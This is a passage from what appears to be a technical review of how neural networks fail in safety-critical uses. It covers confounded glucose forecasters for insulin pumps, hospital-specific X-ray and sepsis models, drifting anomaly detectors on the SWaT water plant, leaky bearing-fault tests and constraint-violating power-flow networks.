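People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin because their immune system has destroyed the cells that make it. The closed loop of sensor, forecast and pump automates part of this treatment. The pump delivers small amounts of background (basal) insulin around the clock, and larger single doses to cover meals or correct high glucose. Emerson, McConville and Guy (2023) point out in *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* that these systems are not fully automatic, because the wearer still has to enter the amount of carbohydrate in each meal.

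Injected insulin can take up to 90 minutes to start working and can stay in the body for seven hours or more, according to *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020). Zhang and colleagues approximate this with a simple decay, in which 78% of a dose is still active after one hour and 37% after four. If a controller waited for each dose to take full effect before giving the next, it would respond far too late, so it has to rely on forecasts.

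The pump also cannot remove insulin once it has delivered it. Another hormone, glucagon, raises glucose, but when Kushner and colleagues wrote, devices could give it only in research settings, because no shelf-stable form suited a pump. If the system delivers too much insulin, the wearer has to eat or drink something sugary. Too little insulin leads to high glucose, which mostly damages organs over years, whereas too much can lower glucose enough to cause a coma or death within hours.

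### How missing meals reverse the effect of insulin

Suppose someone takes six units of insulin with a large meal. An hour later, the meal has raised their glucose by 90 mg/dL and the insulin has lowered it by 30, so the sensor shows a rise of 60. With a meal half the size, they take three units and the sensor shows a rise of 30. If nobody records the meals, the training data contain only doses and glucose readings, and the rule that fits them exactly is that each unit of insulin *raises* glucose by 10 mg/dL, when each unit actually lowered it by 5.

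This is the same confounding as in the reactor example, with the meal in place of the heat load. Kushner and colleagues consider it a likely problem for glucose networks because meal records are hard to collect reliably and many networks have no meal input. Zhang and colleagues note that automated pumps add another source of confounding. The pumps tend to deliver more insulin when glucose is already rising, so insulin and rising glucose appear together in the records even when the patient has not eaten.

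Suppose a controller uses model predictive control, a common design that searches for the dose that should bring glucose closest to a target, according to a forecast. Here the forecast follows the faulty rule. The person's glucose is 60 mg/dL, already too low, and the target is 110. The network forecasts that glucose will stay at 60 without insulin and rise by 10 for each unit, so the controller gives five units. An hour later, the insulin has lowered glucose to 35, and most of the dose has yet to act. The controller now calculates that the person needs another 7.5 units.

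A separate rule that stops the pump at low glucose would prevent this, but not the opposite mistake. If the person's glucose is 250, the network forecasts that any insulin will raise it further, so the controller gives none and glucose stays high.

### Accurate forecasts that respond the wrong way

Kushner and colleagues looked for this fault in networks fitted to real patients' data. They used about 38 days of sensor and pump records per person from the observation period of a clinical trial with 24 or 29 participants (both numbers appear in the paper). The networks predicted glucose an hour ahead from the last 30 minutes of glucose readings and insulin doses. Because the networks had no meal input, the team excluded periods when a recorded meal fell between the inputs and the forecast.

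The team then asked whether adding 0.1 units or less to one of the recent doses could ever raise the forecast. To find out, they used an optimisation program that bounds a network's output over a whole range of inputs, rather than relying on examples. They compared three networks with the assumption that glucose stays at its current level.

| Forecasting method | Root mean square error (mg/dL) | Forecasts within 20% of the true value | Can more insulin raise the forecast? |
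|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 46 | 63% | Yes |
| Network that processes glucose and insulin separately at first | 47 | 62% | Yes |
| The same, with its parameters constrained so that insulin cannot raise the forecast | 46 | 61% | No |
| Assume no change | 56 | 58% | No, because it ignores insulin |

Accuracy gave no reason to prefer the constrained network over the two unconstrained ones. Yet in the unconstrained networks, an extra 0.1 units of insulin, about as much as a pump delivers as background insulin in five minutes, could raise the glucose forecast by roughly 25 mg/dL. None of the three networks was especially accurate, since assuming no change in glucose did only slightly worse on the share of forecasts within 20%.

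Some of the worst cases involved glucose patterns that are rare in patients, so the team repeated the search with 10,800 glucose traces from the trial and let the program choose only the insulin doses. The bounds hardly changed. In one trace, glucose fell from 81 to 43 mg/dL over half an hour. An increase from 0.21 to 0.31 units in the insulin dose given 15 minutes before the last reading raised the forecast from 181 to 208 mg/dL.

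Even the lower forecast is strange, because glucose would have to rise by 138 mg/dL in an hour. People whose glucose is that low usually eat sugar, so the network may have learned from the records to predict a rise after such a low. The last reading may also be a sensor error, because the readings fell by 29 mg/dL in the final five minutes, and Kushner and colleagues give 25 as the largest clinically reasonable change. A pump in use would sometimes receive such readings too.

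These results are worst cases, so they do not measure how often the forecast moves the wrong way. The violations were much larger at normal or low glucose, where an unnecessary dose is most dangerous, than at high glucose. Kushner and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that about 48% of the training readings were high and only 6% were low. The second is that people with high glucose often take insulin without eating, so the records show their glucose falling after a dose.

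Whether meals caused the fault is less certain. The violations persisted after the team removed the recorded meals that fell within the forecast period. The data may still have included unrecorded meals or the effects of food eaten shortly before that period, but the study did not separate these possibilities.

### More data, and meals among the inputs

Emerson and colleagues tested a network that had more data to learn from and meal records among its inputs. Users of home-built automated insulin systems had donated the data. Selecting only people whose software logged every dose left 18 participants and about 1.6 million samples, covering a combined 19 years. The network received four hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate records and predicted glucose only five minutes ahead, so that no unrecorded dose or meal could come between the inputs and the forecast.

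The network's median error was 3.5 mg/dL lower than that of the Hovorka model, a widely used mathematical simulator, and 1.9 mg/dL lower than that of a small network constrained to respond correctly to insulin and carbohydrates. The comparison with the simulator somewhat favours the network, because the team set the simulator's parameters from each person's weight instead of fitting them to that person's glucose.

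To find out how the network used its inputs, the team calculated SHAP values, which divide a forecast among its inputs. Over the four hours after a dose, insulin had a net *positive* contribution of 0.08, with a standard error of 0.04. The network associated insulin with a sharp rise in glucose five minutes after the dose, much too soon for insulin to have any real effect. It also associated carbohydrates with a fall in glucose 95 minutes after a meal, about when glucose normally drops from its peak because the meal's insulin is still working.

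The net effect is small. The method also assumes that inputs are independent, but insulin doses and meals occur together in these records, which Emerson and colleagues acknowledge may distort the values. Even so, the timing of the errors fits the explanation that the network mixed up the effects of insulin and food.

The short forecast also helps explain how a network with this fault can be so accurate. Glucose changes little in five minutes, so it can be predicted mostly from the latest reading. A network could ignore insulin completely and still have a small error.

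The unconstrained network had its largest advantage when glucose was low, with a median error 5.5 mg/dL below the simulator's and 3.5 below the constrained network's. Emerson and colleagues suspect that unrecorded sugar explains this. People with low glucose typically eat 15 to 20 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate, and many do not enter it in their device. Without a record of the food, a model that obeys physiology predicts no recovery, while the unconstrained network predicts one because glucose usually recovers in the records. Its forecasts are therefore more accurate, but it may be a worse safeguard, since the recovery depends on the person noticing the problem and eating.

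The team tried to correct the data in two ways. First, they removed days with unusual carbohydrate totals, on which people had probably left out meals, leaving 1.1 million samples. The estimated effect of insulin became negative in all four hours, but carbohydrates now appeared to lower glucose in the third and fourth hours. Second, they used the simulator to estimate when people had eaten without recording it, and added those meals to the data. Carbohydrates then correctly appeared to raise glucose in every hour, but insulin still appeared to raise it in the fourth. The false rise five minutes after a dose remained after both corrections, probably because people record insulin and meals at the same moment, which neither correction changed.

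Giving the network one person's own notes on exercise and high-fat meals did not help either. The network's median error rose from 1.9 to 2.4 mg/dL, a difference that was not statistically significant. The notes may have been too crude, since they mostly left out how much the person had eaten.

### Guiding a network with a physiological equation

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach and trained a network alongside a simple equation for glucose:

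$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -k\,(G - G_b) - S \cdot \text{IOB} + c \cdot \text{COB}$$

*G* is the person's glucose, which drifts back towards a usual level *G*<sub>b</sub> at a rate *k*. IOB (insulin on board) is the amount of earlier insulin that is still active, and COB (carbohydrates on board) is the corresponding amount for carbohydrates. *S* and *c* cannot be negative, so in this model insulin can never raise glucose and carbohydrates can never lower it.

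During training, the program minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(\hat G_{\text{network}},\, G) + \text{MSE}(\hat G_{\text{network}},\, \hat G_{\text{equation}})$$

MSE is the mean squared error. The first term measures how far the network's forecast is from the true glucose, and the second measures how far it is from the equation's forecast. Training adjusts the network and the equation's four coefficients together, but only the network supplies the final forecast.

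The team compared this guided network with the equation alone and with four unguided networks, including an identical one trained without the second term. The models' results differed greatly on the test of two added units at high glucose, which the gated recurrent unit (GRU) mostly failed.

| Model | Median error at 30 minutes, with background-insulin records (mg/dL) | The same, without those records | Forecast fell or stayed level after two extra units |
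|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 15.81 | 17.32 | 11% |
| LSTM, a related design | 17.52 | 18.90 | 1% |
| Transformer | 16.03 | 18.65 | 41% |
| Identical network, unguided | 16.23 | 16.65 | 71% |
| Guided network | 16.24 | 15.38 | 85% |
| Equation alone | 18.89 | 16.60 | 100% |

The percentages are medians over both kinds of records and all three forecast times. The GRU's small advantage in error over the guided network was not statistically significant, so guidance improved the response with little or no loss of accuracy. But the same network without guidance already passed 71% of the time. Most of the gap between the GRU and the guided network therefore seems to come from the network's design, and guidance accounts for the remaining 14 percentage points. The team trained each network from only one random seed, so chance may also have contributed to these differences.

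A low score at high glucose also suggests that a controller relying on the GRU would tend to withhold insulin from people who need it, which is a different danger from the one in the trace that fell to 43.

The guided network did much worse when the team changed the active-insulin input directly, without adding a new dose. Its forecast moved in the expected direction, or stayed level, only 57% of the time. Two extra units of active insulin lowered the median one-hour forecast by 0.36 mg/dL, whereas the equation itself, with the median coefficients from training, gives a fall of about 6 to 7 mg/dL. A new two-unit correction dose lowered the network's median forecast by 3.90 mg/dL.

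The loss may explain part of this weakness. Its second term compares the network with the equation only on recorded inputs, so training never tests how the network responds when only the insulin changes. The two terms also conflicted. With background-insulin records, the median cosine between the parameter changes from the two terms was −0.90, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. When the team halved the weight of the second term and added a third that fitted the equation directly to measured glucose, forecasts at high glucose became more accurate if background-insulin records were available. But the share of expected responses fell significantly in three of the test settings.

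A forecast that does not move at all also passes this test, but it would not help a controller choose a dose. Miller, Foti and Fox (2020), in *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild*, found something close to this in an LSTM. They fitted models to about four months of records from each of two people and compared forecasts with and without an eight-unit dose of insulin. The LSTM's forecast rose after a 50-gram meal but was about the same in both cases.

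A detailed physiological simulator with fixed parameters had the opposite problem. It responded so strongly to insulin that its forecast reached 0 mg/dL within three to four hours, even with background insulin alone. No living person has a glucose level of zero, so basing a model on physiology does not guarantee plausible outputs. Miller and colleagues got better results by using a neural network to vary the simulator's parameters over time, such as the person's sensitivity to insulin. The combined model responded sensibly to both food and insulin. Its error was 5% lower than the LSTM's at one hour ahead and 36% lower at six, although the LSTM was more accurate up to 30 minutes ahead. The study had only two participants, so it shows that the approach can work but not how well it would work for other people.

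### Research models and pumps in use

All four studies tested their forecasts on recorded data, without connecting a network to a pump, and none reports an injury. Kushner and colleagues inferred the risk of coma or death from the model's behaviour. The studies document a fault that recurs in research models across different datasets and network designs.

People have used other networks, such as AIDANET, in supervised trials. AIDANET was trained to imitate the decisions of an existing control algorithm rather than to predict the person's later glucose. Unrecorded meals should therefore be less likely to reverse its response to insulin, though it would repeat any of the original algorithm's mistakes. Its results are weak evidence about the safety of a controller that relies on a learned glucose forecast.

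A faulty forecaster could also cause harm if developers used it to test pump controllers, even if it never ran in a pump. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts one mathematical simulator in place of animal trials for testing new control algorithms. Emerson and colleagues studied their network as a possible simulator for such tests. If a simulator predicted that insulin raises glucose, developers could approve a dangerous controller and reject a safe one.

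Harm of this kind would be hard to recognise in accident reports. A pump's history shows the glucose readings and the doses, but a low reading after a large dose could also result from exercise or a mistake in counting carbohydrates. To trace the cause to the network, investigators would need the forecast behind the dose and would have to rerun the network with a different dose.

### X-ray networks that recognise the hospital

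Hospitals also use prediction models that advise staff and do not act on the patient directly. Researchers have tested some of these on far more people than any glucose network, often at several hospitals, so they provide better evidence of how models perform at new sites.

The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

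Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. One trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 on images from that hospital and 0.717 on NIH images. Neither network did significantly worse on a third collection, from Indiana, but it included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect anything but a large drop.

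A network trained on both hospitals' training sets had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixed test set from the two hospitals. But within each hospital it was about as good as the network trained there alone, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. In Indiana its AUC was 0.815.

The high score on the mixed set came largely from telling the hospitals apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections but only 20% of the others. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with no other information, gave an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. It relied partly on features such as the markers that show the left or right side of the body.

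To test whether this difference in disease rates could mislead a network, the team built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the mixed test set. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on new images from the same mixture, but not on images from Indiana. Someone who compared the networks only on the mixed test set would have chosen the one that had learned the less useful rule.

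Performance can also drop without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a deep network for detecting COVID-19 on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set that supplied its training images and 0.67 on the other, which extended almost a year further into the pandemic. Differences in the patients, differences in the disease or the original choice of training images could have caused the drop. To examine the effect of that choice, the team repeated the data split 200 times.

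### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic sepsis model, released in 2018 by the hospital record software maker Epic Systems, was designed to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it for routine care. The model was a form of regression with fixed coefficients, not a deep network, but it also had trouble generalising to new sites. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), outside evaluations found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

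One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, much like the surgical ink in the skin-lesion images. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the orders help to predict a diagnosis that someone is close to making. How useful they are depends on the habits of the hospital's doctors.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is based on decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and ran the old version in the background on the same patients. The new version was better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

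All four sites had tuned the new version before using it, so the study does not show how it would perform in a hospital that skipped this step. Even after tuning, one site needed an alarm threshold of 14 out of 100 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another needed 37. The first site would have missed more cases if it had used the second site's threshold. Differences between patients probably explain some of the variation in AUC between sites, since sepsis was about three times as common at one site as at another.

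At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alarm developed sepsis. If a high score counts as correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one correct one. The results also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, mostly because the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available. The new version's correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

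In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one. The evidence of poor predictions therefore concerns a product in routine use, unlike the evidence on glucose networks. But Wong and colleagues measured how well the scores predicted sepsis, not whether false or missing alarms changed what happened to patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A missing alarm delays treatment only if staff also fail to notice the illness, and they may be more likely to miss the illness if most of the alarms they check are false.

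## Industrial control: changing plants, rare faults and infeasible set-points

Factories, waterworks and power grids use neural networks for four main jobs. A soft sensor estimates a quantity that is hard to measure, such as product purity, from easier measurements such as temperature and flow. A fault-diagnosis network identifies which part of a machine is damaged. An anomaly detector raises an alarm when a plant stops behaving normally. A network can also replace a slow optimisation program that calculates set-points, the target values for the plant's controllers.

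Plants record large amounts of data, but most of it shows the same few situations. Controllers hold temperatures, levels and pressures near chosen values, so the records contain little about other values, and faults are rare because operators work to prevent them. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) note both limits, and also that detectors trained at one plant generalise poorly to others. Plants also change over time. In *DAICS*, Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa (2020) mention worn devices, new firmware, a larger tank and a replacement valve that works differently.

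The evidence in this section comes from benchmarks, mainly a small water plant built for research, bearings on test benches and simulated power grids. It shows how large the errors can be, but not how often they have harmed an operating plant. Abdelaty and colleagues cite two real incidents, the Stuxnet worm in Iran and the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, but both were deliberate attacks on control systems and are not evidence of how often neural networks fail by themselves.

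### Soft sensors and laboratory samples

Suppose a refinery measures a distillation column's temperature every second but sends a product sample to the laboratory only three times a day to measure its impurity. A year gives about 31.5 million temperature readings but only 1,095 impurity measurements. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) lists this shortage among the common difficulties with soft sensors. Another is that a plant changes its operating conditions when demand or raw material prices change, and a soft sensor developed under the old conditions may then perform badly.

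A common fix is bias updating, which shifts the soft sensor's estimates towards the latest laboratory result. If the laboratory measures 2.0% impurity and the soft sensor estimated 1.6%, the software adds 0.4 percentage points to later estimates. This works as long as the error stays the same. Suppose, though, that impurity rises by one percentage point per degree, but the network has learned a rise of only half a point. After the column warms by two degrees, the true impurity is 4.0% and the corrected estimate is only 3.0%.

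Retraining can correct the slope as well, but it needs laboratory samples from the new conditions. At three a day, collecting 100 takes more than a month. *A Novel Method For Designing Transferable Soft Sensors And Its Application* (2020) therefore proposes transfer learning, which starts from a network trained on a related task and so needs fewer new samples. This shortens the wait, but the first estimates after a change still come from a network trained without data from the new conditions.

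### An anomaly detector for a water plant

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), in Singapore, is a small working plant that purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages. Its public dataset contains readings from 25 sensors and 26 actuators, taken once a second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for seven days, and during the other four researchers carried out 36 attacks, for example by opening a valve to make a tank overflow. The attacks stand in for faults, which are too rare to record in such numbers. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) calls SWaT probably the most used dataset for testing detectors of this kind.

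Many of these detectors are autoencoders, which compress a short window of readings and then try to reconstruct it. Engineers train the network on normal data only, so it learns regularities such as a tank's level rising while its inlet valve is open. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *CANDI*, score each window by its average squared reconstruction error:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{D\,L}\,\big\lVert X_t - \hat X_t \big\rVert^2$$

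Here $X_t$ is the window that ends at time *t*, $\hat X_t$ is its reconstruction, *D* is the number of signals and *L* is the length of the window. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Kim and colleagues set the threshold so that a chosen share of normal validation windows, such as 0.5%, score above it. If the plant's normal behaviour never changed, the detector would give false alarms for about 0.5% of normal readings, or about seven minutes a day.

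Normal behaviour in SWaT changed between the training and test periods. Abdelaty and colleagues found that the conductivity sensor AIT201 read between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training week and between 168 and 267 in the test period. The backup pump P102 stayed in one state throughout training but later also took a second, equally normal one. A backup pump runs only when the main pump stops, so it may well not run during a week of data collection. According to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), 14 pump signals are constant in the training data. A network trained on this data has no examples of how the other readings respond when one of these pumps switches.

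Kim and colleagues measured the effect on an autoencoder. They report the AUC and the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of abnormal readings that the detector finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They compared a fixed autoencoder with two methods that keep training it during use.

| Detector on SWaT | AUC | F1 with the threshold at 0.5% | F1 with the threshold at 5% |
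|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed after training | 0.827 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| M2N2, which retrains the whole network on readings that it classifies as normal | 0.891 | 0.711 | 0.636 |
| CANDI, which trains a small added module on selected readings | 0.889 | 0.752 | 0.624 |

The fixed detector was barely useful at these thresholds. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) gives counts that put attacks at about 12% of the readings in the test period, so an alarm that was always on would have an F1 of about 0.22. Yet the detector's AUC of 0.827 means it still ranked most attack readings above most normal ones. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that normal readings scored higher in the test period than in the training week and crossed a threshold set on the older data. Raising the threshold would remove some of these false alarms, but Abdelaty and colleagues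 argue that a plant also has to update the model.

Adapting the detector during use recovers much of the lost performance, but can also teach it to accept faults. CANDI adapts by learning from alarms it judges to be false. It compares each alarm, in the network's compressed representation, with normal validation windows that also scored above the threshold, and treats close matches as normal. On two datasets from computer servers, roughly 10% and 25% of the alarms it treated as normal were real anomalies. Detection still improved overall, but a slowly developing fault could be especially dangerous because it resembles ordinary ageing.

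CANDI also depends on leaving the original network unchanged. When Kim and colleagues used the selected windows to update all the network's parameters, F1 on SWaT at the 5% threshold fell to 0.22, lower than without any adaptation.

### Why published SWaT scores are hard to compare

Some detectors get higher scores because their developers leave out the signals that changed. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) compares each signal's distribution in the training and test periods and excludes those that differ greatly, since they would cause many false alarms. The survey of datasets reports that this work reached an F1 of 0.879 with principal component analysis, a linear method much simpler than a deep network. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) also excludes AIT201 and one of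 the pumps.

An operator cannot choose signals this way before installing a detector, because the comparison needs data recorded later. When no test data exist, Kravchik and Shabtai suggest comparing the first and second halves of the training data, and repeating the check during operation. This is practical, but it finds only signals that have already drifted, and a detector that ignores a sensor will miss faults that appear only in that sensor's readings. They also found that all but one of the signals in BATADAL, a simulated water network, were stable, so testing a detector only on that simulation would reveal little about how it handles drift.

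The choice of test data can also hide the shift. For one of its detectors, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* takes the normal test readings from the last 15% of the seven-day recording that also supplies the training data. This tests whether the detector can tell attacks from the normal behaviour of the training week, but not how many false alarms it would give in the following week. *PhaseNet++* (2026) combines 2,080 held-out normal windows with 546 attack windows, so attacks make up 21% of its test set. A higher share of attacks raises precision, and therefore F1, even if the detector is no better.

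Many papers also use a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. A program that ignored the sensors and flagged 1% of readings at random would flag about 3,950 of the 395,298 normal readings in the SWaT test period. It would also flag at least one reading in almost every attack, since an attack of average length (550 seconds) has only a 0.4% chance of being missed. Its F1 would be about 0.96 with point adjustment and 0.02 without it. *Position* (2024) includes a random detector among its baselines to expose this problem, and *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) examines the metrics proposed as replacements.

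The rule does have a practical justification. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* argues that operators care whether they learn of a fault at all, not how many seconds of it the detector flags. Scoring every second separately also distorts the results. SWaT's longest attack lasted about nine hours and supplies more than half of the attack readings, so a detector's score depends heavily on that one event.

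These differences make recent results hard to rank. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.832 on SWaT, higher than CANDI's 0.752, but the two studies followed different procedures. The same method scored 0.615 on WADI, a water distribution testbed built by the same researchers as SWaT. The paper partly attributes this lower score to three of the 15 WADI attacks being smaller than the normal noise in the process.

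### Bearing faults and recordings of the same bearing

Bearings support the turning shafts of motors and pumps. A crack in a bearing's rings or balls changes how the machine vibrates. To train a diagnostic network, engineers record vibrations from healthy and damaged bearings, cut the recordings into short segments and label each segment with the type of fault.

Splitting the segments at random causes the same kind of leakage as with video frames. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) explains that each bearing has its own vibration pattern and, in most datasets, only one condition, either healthy or damaged in a particular way. A network that recognises the bearing can therefore predict its condition, much as the X-ray networks could use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

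They illustrate this with 48 simulated bearings, half of them faulty. Three features carry information about the fault, and 48 others each identify one bearing. In each informative feature, faulty bearings differ from healthy ones by 1.5 standard deviations of the noise. The best possible rule for an unseen bearing averages the three features and places the threshold halfway between the two groups. Its accuracy is

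$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \approx 90.3\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On new samples from the training bearings, a simple linear classifier scored above this limit. On unseen bearings, it did worse than a small decision tree once there were at least four training bearings, although the leaky test had ranked it higher.

Vieira and colleagues trained a network on data from real bearings and then changed only the test set. Earlier comparisons had also changed the training set, so part of the drop in those comparisons could have come from training on fewer bearings. The AUCs below are averages over the fault types, for networks that received the frequency spectrum of the vibrations.

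| Dataset | Unseen bearings | Training bearings in a new condition | Held-back parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Ottawa | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Paderborn University | 0.61 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Case Western Reserve University | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new condition was a different operating setting at Paderborn and a different motor load at Case Western. At Ottawa it was a more severe fault, and only some of the test recordings came from bearings used in training. In the Paderborn data, a new operating setting lowered the AUC by 0.08, while new bearings lowered it by 0.39. A test that changes the load but keeps the same bearings therefore leaves out most of the difficulty. The Case Western networks were trained on three recordings, one per fault type, so their perfect scores on the same bearings are especially uninformative.

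Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine by operating condition or noise level, and one did not describe its split. Seventeen reported results above 97%, including several of 100%. The 18 papers show that such splits are still common, although they are not a random sample of the field, since the team picked eight of them separately.

Careful tuning raised the AUC on unseen bearings to 0.93 for Ottawa and 0.80 for Paderborn. These are averages, and the results varied widely between faults. On the Paderborn data, a network set to catch 90% of damaged outer rings would also have flagged 60% of the bearings without that fault. On the Case Western data, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) using features chosen by engineers reached 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best deep network. Vieira and colleagues suspect that leaky tests have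 made deep networks look better than simpler methods, because large networks are good at memorising.

Training on more bearings improved results on every dataset, even when the total number of training samples stayed the same. Recording the same bearings for longer helps much less, since it adds no new vibration patterns. This supports the view that better data can remove part of the problem. Some earlier studies report much higher results on Paderborn with apparently proper splits, including 98.3% accuracy in the dataset's original paper, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce them.

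All of these tests used bearings on the same test bench for training and testing. Moving to another machine also changes the mounting, the sensor position and the background vibration. Vieira and colleagues call this a harder problem that may need special adaptation methods. They recommend that anyone who plans to use a network on new machines test it on whole machines held out from training.

### Set-points that overload a power grid

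Grid operators must decide how much power each generator should produce. They want the cheapest combination that meets demand without exceeding the limits of any generator or transmission line. This is the optimal power flow problem. In a common simplified version, called DC optimal power flow, it reads

$$\min_{p,\,\theta}\; c^{\top}p \quad\text{subject to}\quad M_g\,p - M_d\,d = B\,\theta,\qquad p^{\min}\le p\le p^{\max},\qquad f^{\min}\le B_{\text{line}}\,\theta\le f^{\max}$$

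The vector *p* contains the generators' outputs, *c* their costs and *d* the demands. The voltage angles *θ* determine how power flows through the lines, and the matrices describe the grid's layout. The first constraint balances power at every point of the grid, and the others keep the generators and lines within their limits.

Operators have to solve this problem repeatedly for many possible levels of demand and renewable generation. A neural network trained on solved examples can produce a solution about 100 times faster, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the solution will satisfy the constraints.

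In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) measured how badly such networks can break them. For each of seven simulated grids, they varied every demand between 60% and 100% of its maximum, solved 100,000 examples, and trained small ReLU networks on 80% of them. The networks did not predict the output of one generator, the slack generator, which supplies whatever the predicted generators leave uncovered. Total supply therefore always matches demand, but an error in the predictions can push the slack generator beyond its own limits.

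The team then translated each trained network into an optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable recorded whether each ReLU was active, so a solver could search the whole range of demands for the largest violation. The solver's answer is exact, so no demand in that range can cause a larger violation. Each figure below is an average over five networks.

| Simulated grid | Maximum total demand (MW) | Average error (% of generator range) | Largest generator violation in the 100,000 examples (MW) | Largest possible generator violation (MW) | Largest possible line overload (MW) |
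|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 nodes | 6,254 | 0.07 | 52 | 271 | 120 |
| 57 nodes | 1,251 | 0.01 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 118 nodes | 4,242 | 0.31 | 149 | 998 | 511 |
| 162 nodes | 7,239 | 0.61 | 228 | 1,563 | 974 |
| 300 nodes | 23,526 | 0.90 | 475 | 3,659 | 3,449 |

In the 118-node grid, the average error was 0.31%, but a violation of 998 MW, nearly a quarter of the maximum demand, was possible. The largest violation among the 100,000 random examples was only 149 MW. The worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range, and random examples almost never reach the corners of a space with so many dimensions. This grid has 99 separate demands, and if each varies independently and uniformly, the probability that all of them fall in the top or bottom tenth of their ranges is $0.2^{99}$, or less than one in $10^{69}$.

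Many of these corners may never occur in practice. Neighbouring towns tend to use more electricity at the same time, so one is unlikely to be at its maximum while all the towns around it are at their minimum. The worst-case figures don't show how often large violations would happen, but smaller violations were common. In the 300-node grid, the largest line overload averaged 96 MW over the ordinary test examples. For the 57-node grid, the method proved that no demand in the range could overload a line.

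Venzke and colleagues found that training a network on a wider range of demands than it will meet in use reduces its worst-case violations. In three of the grids, they kept the same networks but narrowed the range of use to between 68% and 92% of maximum demand, and the worst-case violations fell to less than a fifth of their original size. Covering the full range this way would require training examples from above 100% of maximum demand, where the problem often has no solution for the network to learn from.

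A feasibility-repair step can correct the violations that remain. It takes the network's proposal $\hat p$ and finds the nearest set of outputs that meets all the constraints:

$$\min_{p,\,\theta}\; \lVert p-\hat p\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to the same constraints as before}$$

If any feasible solution exists, the repaired set-points satisfy the balance and all the limits in the model, however bad the proposal was. They may cost more than the optimum, because the repair looks for the closest feasible solution rather than the cheapest. The repair is also an optimisation problem, so solving it uses up some of the time the network saved. Software can skip the repair when the proposal already meets the limits, and checking this takes only a few matrix multiplications. Alternatively, a conventional solver can start from the network's proposal, which gives a smaller speed-up, but the solver still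 determines the final set-points.

Repair guarantees only that the set-points satisfy the simplified model. The DC version treats voltages as constant, so actual power flows can still exceed a limit that the repaired set-points meet in the model. The repair step also needs the current layout of the grid. A storm or planned maintenance can take a line out of service, although Venzke and colleagues assume that the layout never changes. Operators can give the repair step the new layout immediately, whereas the neural network would need new solved examples and retraining.

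## Driving: unfamiliar scenes and impossible trajectories

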